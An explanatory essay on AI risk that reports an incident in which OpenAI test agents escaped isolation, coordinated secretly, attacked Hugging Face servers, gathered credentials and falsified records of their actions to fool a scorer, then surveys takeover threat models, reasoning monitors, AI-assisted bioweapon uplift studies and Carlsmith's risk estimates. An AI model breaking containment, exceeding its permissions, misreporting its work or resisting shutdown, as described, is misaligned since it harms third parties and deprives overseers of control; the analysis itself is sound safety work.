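In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in less than a week. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained complete control of at least one.

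Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents weren't mainly looking for the answers. Within hours they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got it. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. (An agent could have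 several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.)

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had got their answers, so they could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had, without breaking into another company.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, because it considered this manipulation. But these doubts rarely changed what agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found that the agents didn't try to alert any human and very rarely considered it.

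About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, but the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious attempts. In every case they saw, the agent's stated aim was to trick the automatic scorer rather than people, though people might have read the same records. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, describes one of the worst attempts to deceive humans that the investigators found, in which an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description.

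The investigation was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

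According to OpenAI, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI believes the secret communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

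### The start of a takeover or a badly contained test

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same sequence of events as a takeover attempt would. By his account, it differed in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He worries that the systems of 2028 could fail in the same way. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports how he thinks such a failure could escalate. An AI trying to protect its score would prefer people to be distracted, or to depend on systems it had already hacked. It might then take control of one company and spread to others, recruiting human allies along the way.

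Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She found large teams of agents whose members sometimes gave up their own chance of success to help the others, when she had expected a few agents that had broken out separately. She fears that a group of agents could next keep running secretly inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Governments and armies might depend on the company's AI by the time anyone found out. She thought agents would probably be able to establish such a group within six months, but that a takeover would also require people to miss it at every later stage.

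Her 50 per cent is an impression, because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The two things that Christiano says were missing may also be by far the largest part of that distance. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nearly everything they did was for that purpose.

Other people see the incident as a badly contained test. Readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no outside connection, and whether "rogue" was the right word for a system trying very hard to complete its task. The programmer Simon Willison called it an accidental attack in *My comment on Now we have a timeline* (2026), and suspected that the way OpenAI was training the model was key to what went wrong. OpenAI had also missed several chances to stop the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed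 agents reaching the internet in late May. After another alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided the test could continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But poor isolation only explains how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them kept attacking a company they knew was outside their task. Isolation is also a poor long-term remedy for agents that people use, because most useful work requires access to the internet and other people's systems.

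A related objection is that such failures are ordinary bugs, which companies will fix as they fix other software. OpenAI has identified specific causes, including cheating and excessive persistence, and can change its training to discourage them. But customers want agents that persist and work together. Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, says in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that it's "not something you can solve overnight". One would also expect ordinary bugs to become rarer as developers fixed them, but OpenAI reports that the reward hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have become more capable, even though it has invested heavily in finding and fixing them.

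### Whether AI needs a will to survive

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, has long argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In his view, humans want to survive and gain status because evolution gave them those drives, and a machine will lack them unless someone builds them in. Hinton disagrees, and in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) he points to models that tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown.

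The behavior of the Hugging Face agents gives some support to LeCun's view. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, and one agreed to go ahead even if it meant "permadeath". Most animals would not do this. But the same agents eagerly collected passwords and access to other people's computers, and 66 of the 100 in the sample showed a general interest in acquiring such things.

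That combination fits instrumental convergence quite well. The theory predicts a system will protect itself when it needs to keep running to reach its goal. Most of the agents that volunteered thought their own scores were already lost, so they had little to protect, but passwords could still help the rest of the group. So LeCun may be right that machines have no survival instinct, but these agents did serious damage without one.

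### Where MIRI, Christiano and MacAskill disagree

MIRI is the most pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leaves out that condition, but they intend it, according to *Book Review*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong. The reviewer agrees with the book except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

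Soares, explaining MIRI's reasons to Mounk, says that people grow modern AI rather than build it. A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but training an AI adjusts about a trillion numbers, and nobody can find the one among them that made a chatbot threaten a reporter. MIRI also expects AI to pass human ability quickly. It notes that in the board game Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If AI in general improved as fast, developers would have little time to discover and correct a wrong goal while they could still switch the system off.

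MacAskill found the book disappointing. Even so, in the 2025 discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of AI takeover high, "but not extremely high", and recommended trying every measure that helps. He thought Christiano broadly shared this view, but Christiano has since become more alarmed.

| | If companies go ahead with today's methods | What safety work can achieve | What people should do |
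|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone | Too little to matter without a halt | Stop development worldwide |
| Christiano | A takeover is about as likely as not if they go as fast as they can | Promising but partial fixes | Slow down now and prepare to stop |
| MacAskill | A takeover is a serious danger but will probably not happen | Many measures that each reduce the risk | Do most of them at once, including some that slow an intelligence explosion |

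MIRI and MacAskill disagree about whether current work could be enough. MIRI usually holds that this work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill questions how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, since researchers may have help from AI systems nearly as capable as people, and could gain extra time by controlling those systems or even making deals with them. He sees no convincing case that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

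They also disagree about speed. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. That would be very fast, but it would leave more time to learn from mistakes than a sudden jump to a "godlike" superintelligence. He puts the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 per cent.

MacAskill also argues that developers can test models in a wide variety of situations. A reader replied that they can't safely test the situation that matters, in which a model really could overpower humanity, and that good behaviour in harmless tests may not carry over to it. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views. Researchers learned a great deal from a system far too weak to take over the world, but only after it had broken out of its test.

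*A reply to MacAskill* also argues, without relying on certainty, that if it's hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to build superintelligence would end well, the race has at least a one in ten chance of ruining the world. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for 10 per cent. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't defend the race, nor does he want to. A MIRI supporter and a critic of the book went through the disagreement and found that MacAskill probably agreed with MIRI that AI companies are reckless and that governments should monitor large stocks of computing power.

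Overstated certainty can do harm. MacAskill describes a donor who took the danger very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but wouldn't discuss it, thinking that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which seemed hopeless. Olvera suspects that some people who sound certain of doom are exaggerating to spur others to act. Separately, Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that the book leaves some of its premises partly unexplained.

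Christiano agrees with MIRI that the present course is dangerous, but his argument makes weaker assumptions. He thinks an AI's wish for a high score would be enough to turn it against human control, even if training didn't produce an alien goal that nobody could foresee. His argument also fails more easily, because an AI that got its score might want nothing more.

In 2025 MacAskill was largely undecided about whether to speed up or slow down AI development at that stage. He leaned towards thinking faster progress was mildly good, because an earlier intelligence explosion would have fewer chips to run on and society would take notice sooner. Christiano now wants companies to slow down immediately, so in practice he is closer to MIRI's position than to MacAskill's.

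### Whether alignment is improving

The hopeful view depends on alignment research keeping up with AI's abilities. One of its successes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent and which made today's chatbots possible. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. But Christiano told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that the method is extremely difficult to scale up and "will probably break down at some point". People can't reliably rate work they don't understand. He runs a research centre that is looking for an alternative, and puts its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

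Encouragingly, investigators of the Hugging Face incident could read the agents' reasoning in something close to plain English. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions but did not try to falsify their reasoning, even when they were planning to cheat. OpenAI is now using much more computing power to monitor such reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. This could work well as long as models keep reasoning in words that people can follow. But if developers penalised suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to keep them out of its visible reasoning, just as it can learn to hide other forms of cheating.

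Models' growing awareness of tests makes progress harder to confirm. If a new model cheats half as often in tests as the last one did, its training may have improved, or it may be better at recognising tests. A fall in cheating on real work, where a model has no reason to suspect a test, would be better evidence. Irving is fairly optimistic that the problem has a solution, but he talked about someone having found it 50, 100 or 1,000 years from now.

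## Terrorists, AI and biological weapons

Solving the alignment problem would not stop people from misusing AI. Effective altruists who worry about misuse think above all of biological weapons, since a contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Some people want to kill on a vast scale.
2. Most of them have failed because they lacked the skill, not the will.
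3. AI supplies the skill.
4. Safeguards and restricted access will fail to keep it from them.
5. Defences will come too late.

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a heartbroken teenager in 2029 who asks an AI model without safeguards to destroy the human race. The model designs viruses and orders them from an unlicensed laboratory, and nine in ten people die. Smith says he is fairly calm about most AI risks, but he gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 per cent chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30 per cent chance of causing world-changing destruction. Both figures are off the top of his head, and he gives no date for either. His scenario requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with its own goals, so someone could accept it while rejecting everything effective altruists believe about AI takeover.

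### Why effective altruists feared engineered pandemics first

The movement was funding work on pandemics years before chatbots could answer questions about them. Humans have survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that a natural plague is very unlikely to wipe them out in any one century. But that record is no evidence that they would survive a disease somebody designed. Ord therefore put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and the risk from natural ones at only 1 in 10,000. The tools of biotechnology were also getting cheaper every year, and few philanthropists were interested in the problem.

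The history of bioterrorism supports the first step of the argument and partly supports the second. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks appear to have killed nobody. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. So people with the will exist, and the rare person who also has the skill is dangerous. But Aum's failure with biological weapons is evidence against the view that terrorists lack only knowledge, because the cult had trained scientists.

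AI changed the estimate because it might greatly increase the number of people with the skill. Suppose that 10,000 people in the world could make a pandemic weapon, and that one person in a million would want to. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raised the number of capable people to 10 million, the expected number would be ten. These figures are invented, and scientists may be more or less likely than other people to want to kill. The calculation still shows why so much research is about what AI can do for beginners. A tool that only made experts faster would add few people with both the skill and the desire, though it could still help a government that already wanted such a weapon.

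### From written tests to the laboratory

In 2023 and 2024, the first studies of how much AI helps people with biology mostly had participants find information or write plans. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 helped mildly at most. These results are now only of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's.

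By mid-2025 AI was a great help with work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models often did better alone than the beginners did using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of them.

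A much larger experiment had beginners work with living cells in a real laboratory instead of answering questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

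| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Almost everyone failed, and the number of successes in the two groups differed by one. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

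The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The same analysis put the gain for the three core tasks together at only about 1.3. The gain may not have compounded to about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) because the people who manage one task tend to be those who manage the next. The AI group was nonetheless ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

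The trial was also easier in some ways than what real terrorists would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways it was harder, because they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to work alone.

### Whether lack of hands-on skill will keep protecting people

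The most common objection to the third step is that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. In *AI让生物武器更易研发*, Lianhe Zaobao quotes Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, as saying that having a method is still different from being able to carry it out. The trial seems to strongly support his view.

Part of the failure, however, was the AI's fault. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). One task began with a planning step at the computer, where AI should have been most useful. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of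 those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The 29 may have been the more careful workers, so the others might not have matched their success rate even with good advice.

The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift. Nobody appears to have published one, so the only large randomised trial of hands-on work tested models that are now more than a year old. That trial doesn't prove that today's AI can't help a beginner in the laboratory, or that better advice would have closed the gap.

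Some tacit skills are also much harder to learn than others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, whereas diagnosing a problem that nobody has written about takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which high-school students learn every year. This is a good reason not to rely on inexperience to prevent attacks. But about 94 per cent of the trial's participants did not finish, despite having about 150 hours in a stocked laboratory, so learning individual skills within weeks seems much easier than combining them without help.

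Materials are a further obstacle, since laboratory work still takes equipment and supplies worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to the experts in Lianhe Zaobao's article. That expense would stop most angry teenagers, though it would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo. The experts also worry that automated laboratories will lower the practical barriers further. The trial doesn't show how much of an obstacle materials are, because it left out buying them and setting up a laboratory.

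### What the developers have concluded

AI companies test their own models for biological danger and tighten their safeguards when a model passes a threshold. Anthropic's concern has shifted from beginners to experts using its models. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give people meaningful help towards a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

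Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision for an earlier model "much less clear" than before, and said in the card for *Claude Fable 5* that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

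CB-1 doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory trial. The models are a year apart, and a company deciding on safeguards has reason to act before it has proof. CB-1 is a judgement about what a model could do without its filters, and doesn't mean that anyone has used one to make a weapon.

In November, Anthropic also kept the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Part of it comes from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours for a demanding research task on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found "subtle yet pervasive failures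 of judgment".

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has explained what result would have changed it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording looks harder to satisfy, so "threshold not reached" in two successive years may not refer to the same threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also notes that the ruling depends heavily on exercises with human participants. These exercises are slow to repeat, and Anthropic releases a new model every couple of months.

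### Whether safeguards will hold

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. The public one, Fable, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Vetted scientists can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest public version blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than the one before. Anthropic says the new version is just as secure and stops fewer harmless users.

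Companies can't block everything because that would also block those harmless users. Malicious research often looks much like ordinary research, and a biologist designing a vaccine asks many of the questions an attacker would.

The record so far gives some support to both sides. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from mid-2025 models despite their safeguards. A year later, Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that for 11 months Anthropic's biological filters had not covered exchanges with its contractors. The gap resulted from an oversight, not an attack, at a company that takes the risk more seriously than most. On the other hand, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News,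 2026) covers the company's announcement in September that it had blocked scientists whose work could support weapons development.

There were five such cases, all involving researchers outside the United States. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The cases bear on another objection, that very few groups are both able and willing to attempt such a weapon. Governments are able, but the disease could spread to their own people, and terrorists seldom have the ability. The five cases can't show how many others went unnoticed, but they suggest that the first people to use AI for this kind of work may be trained and backed by institutions. That fits Anthropic's worry about well-resourced attackers better than it fits Smith's teenager.

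### Why open-weight models matter

None of these controls works on an open-weight model. Once a developer has published the parameters, anyone can run the model privately or alter it, so no company sees the questions and nobody can take back the answers. The safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse, and how long depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Anthropic treated its June 2026 model as having reached CB-1. If the lag is about four months, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model by October. The results of the laboratory trial came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after participants finished work on 22 August 2025. Open-weight models could therefore have caught up with the models in the trial before the public learned how much those models helped. Governments usually need more than four months to write a regulation, let alone to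 build up stocks of protective equipment.

The estimate depends on which test one uses, and a four-month lag in programming or mathematics doesn't prove that a model able to advise on bioweapons will be free to download four months after the first closed one exists. The lag in dangerous biology may differ because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The team behind Evo, a family of models that learn from genetic sequences as chatbots learn from text, excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants. But because an attacker needs just one model, this works only if every leading open-weight developer does it.

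Specialised biology models may come to matter more than chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on today's risk, but that this could change as models built for biology improve. Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* reports that researchers used Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Experts picked designs from thousands of candidates and made 302 of them, of which only 16 worked. Smith correctly takes this as evidence that AI can already make viruses not found in nature, but these viruses attack only bacteria. Making one that causes disease in humans would be a large further step, and nobody has shown how soon AI could make this possible.

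Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a lightweight model with the right biological data can do work of this kind. For superintelligence, many people favour rules that apply only to the largest training runs, but such rules could miss these smaller models.

### Whether defences could keep up

AI could also help defenders by designing vaccines and drugs within days of an outbreak. Smith replies that design was never the slow part. Covid vaccines took months to reach people even after they existed. An attacker also has a head start, and if infected people can spread the disease before they fall ill, many will have caught it before anyone begins work on a vaccine.

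His argument is weaker against defences that are already in place. Good masks and clean indoor air work even against an unidentified disease, and regular sewage testing could reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also refuse suspicious orders, making it harder to turn a design into a virus. This safeguard works regardless of what the AI can do or who released it, so it is especially valuable if open-weight models can't be controlled. Biosecurity experts gave tempered praise to new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in Science that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* highlighted in November. But Smith's scenario depends on an unlicensed laboratory abroad, which such rules wouldn't reach unless other countries adopted them too.

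RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, and recommends several layers of protection, including restricted access, screening and deterrence. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If one AI system could help an attacker past all of them, several weak layers might be little better than one. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* says that quite a few scientists consider the present measures sufficient.

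### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Even if every step of the argument is right, the result would be a catastrophe but not necessarily extinction. In Smith's scenario, 5 per cent of people get antiviral drugs in time and another 5 per cent are naturally resistant. That leaves about 800 million survivors, roughly as many people as were alive in 1750. Smith says they would revert to the Stone Age within months. They would suffer terribly without power stations and supply chains, but they would have libraries, tools and many engineers, and the world of 1750 was far more advanced than the Stone Age.

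He also cites the Americas, where Old World diseases may have killed around 90 per cent of the population. They did so over generations, alongside war and enslavement, and destroyed whole societies without wiping out the continent's peoples. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach even remote islands and isolated communities. The difference between 90 and 100 per cent is enormous for an effective altruist who counts future generations, but for everybody else it hardly affects how hard one should try to prevent such an attack.

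Losing control to AI differs from a terrorist's pandemic, after which the survivors would still be in charge, though weakened governments might rely more on AI or be less able to supervise it. The two dangers could combine if an AI with its own goals used a biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence so far that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

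### Whether national security agencies will deal with it

Even effective altruists who agree that AI-enabled bioterrorism is a danger disagree about whether they should work on it. One respondent to the February summit survey wanted the community to put less effort into it, because they thought national security agencies were more likely to handle this risk than any other in the near term. The respondent preferred to work on authoritarian takeover, where those same agencies might be the threat. Another respondent, however, saw biosecurity, along with information and nuclear security, as a way to avoid takeover.

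The first view follows from the movement's habit of favouring neglected problems. Agencies have secret intelligence, police powers and budgets that no charity can match, and stopping terrorists is already their job. The recent American rules on DNA and Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab give this view some support. The lab has £100 million of public money and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

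But the agencies responsible for this problem may not be ready for it. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which the movement's largest funder has supported for a decade, wrote in August that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of viruses designed by AI. Smith thinks relatively few people are working on AI-enabled bioterrorism. The best evidence on uplift came from the laboratory trial, not from a security agency. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. Repeating it with 2026 models would cost very little compared with a national security budget and would let those agencies measure how much of the old barrier is left.

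## How the arguments are turned into a probability

The argument that AI could cause a disaster has several steps: very capable AI may come soon, it could overpower humanity, and it might try to. One way to estimate the chance of disaster is to give each step a probability and multiply them. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each figure in the table is the probability he gave a premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

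| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
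| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's overall estimate came to about 5 per cent. He gave premise 3 a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. Premise 5 is also far from certain, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage Hurricane Katrina did, and people might still regain control after a loss that large. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

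### Changing the premises

Most of the news about AI since 2021 bears on the first two premises. Companies now sell agents that make plans, and many forecasters expect AI to outperform the best researchers long before 2070. But someone who became certain of both premises and kept Carlsmith's other figures would raise the probability only to 9.9 per cent. Premises 3 and 5 leave far more room for disagreement.

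| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both certain | 9.9% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both at 80% | 20.6% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both at 10% | 0.3% |

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and many gave their own figures, which varied widely. Four examples are the figures from Thorstad, the philosopher who thinks the movement overstates the value of reducing existential risk; Ben Garfinkel of the research centre GovAI; and the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo.

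| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed about when such AI would be possible, yet their final probabilities differ by a factor of more than three million. Most of the difference comes from their figures for premises 3 and 5. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his final probability would have been about 0.7 per cent.

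### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

People are often reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who gives 80 per cent to every premise gets 51 per cent from three premises, 26 per cent from six and 11 per cent from ten, even if the ten only split the first three into smaller steps. Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. He didn't consider this much of a safeguard, because he had spent a long time thinking in terms of his original six premises.

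Forecasters must also imagine that the earlier premises have come true, which is hard. For premise 5, that means a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage because people ignored or mishandled earlier warnings. Such a world probably has weak governments, reckless companies or an unusually difficult technical problem, any of which would make the next failure more likely. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will give premise 5 too low a probability.

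Soares, of MIRI, made a more basic complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he called the 5 per cent "much too low". He thought that survival, rather than disaster, was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If disaster requires six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of disaster is 26 per cent. If survival requires six such steps, the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. In the forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger, then Soares's colleague, pointed out that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he found remarkably confident.

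None of this proves that the true figure is higher. Some events need several things to happen, and an argument with few premises can leave some of them out. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about arguments with many stages, gave an overall probability of 65 per cent, although his six figures multiply to 44 per cent. He may have been right to correct for the method, but the 21 points he added are a judgement that nobody can check by arithmetic.

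A list of premises also describes only one route to catastrophe. Humanity could lose control to an AI that doesn't fit Carlsmith's definition, or to one that people built out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points. He left out scenarios in which people use obedient AI to seize power. Lifland put the chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's route at 30 per cent, and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 per cent.

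### Where the figures come from

Thorstad's low figures rest on the objection to instrumental convergence that an agent won't necessarily do everything that would help it. A toddler or a toad would benefit from more power, but neither tries to overthrow humanity. He thinks Carlsmith needed to show that AI systems would try to, and that the mathematical theorems people cite for this don't show it.

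Carlsmith's defenders can answer that whether an attempt makes sense depends on what it would take and how likely it is to succeed, and a toad has no chance. His premises concern systems that plan well and understand how power is useful. This explains why such a system might act differently from a toad, but not what goals it would have. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of a test score, Thorstad's 0.1 per cent for premise 3 is hard to defend. The attack is much weaker evidence against his 0.5 per cent for premise 5, because the agents did not come close to gaining permanent control of anything.

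One person's estimate can also vary widely. Carlsmith got from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high figures for his premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He warned that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own figures without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be 4. The two men's estimates were close, but both belonged to the same small field and were answering questions Carlsmith had written.

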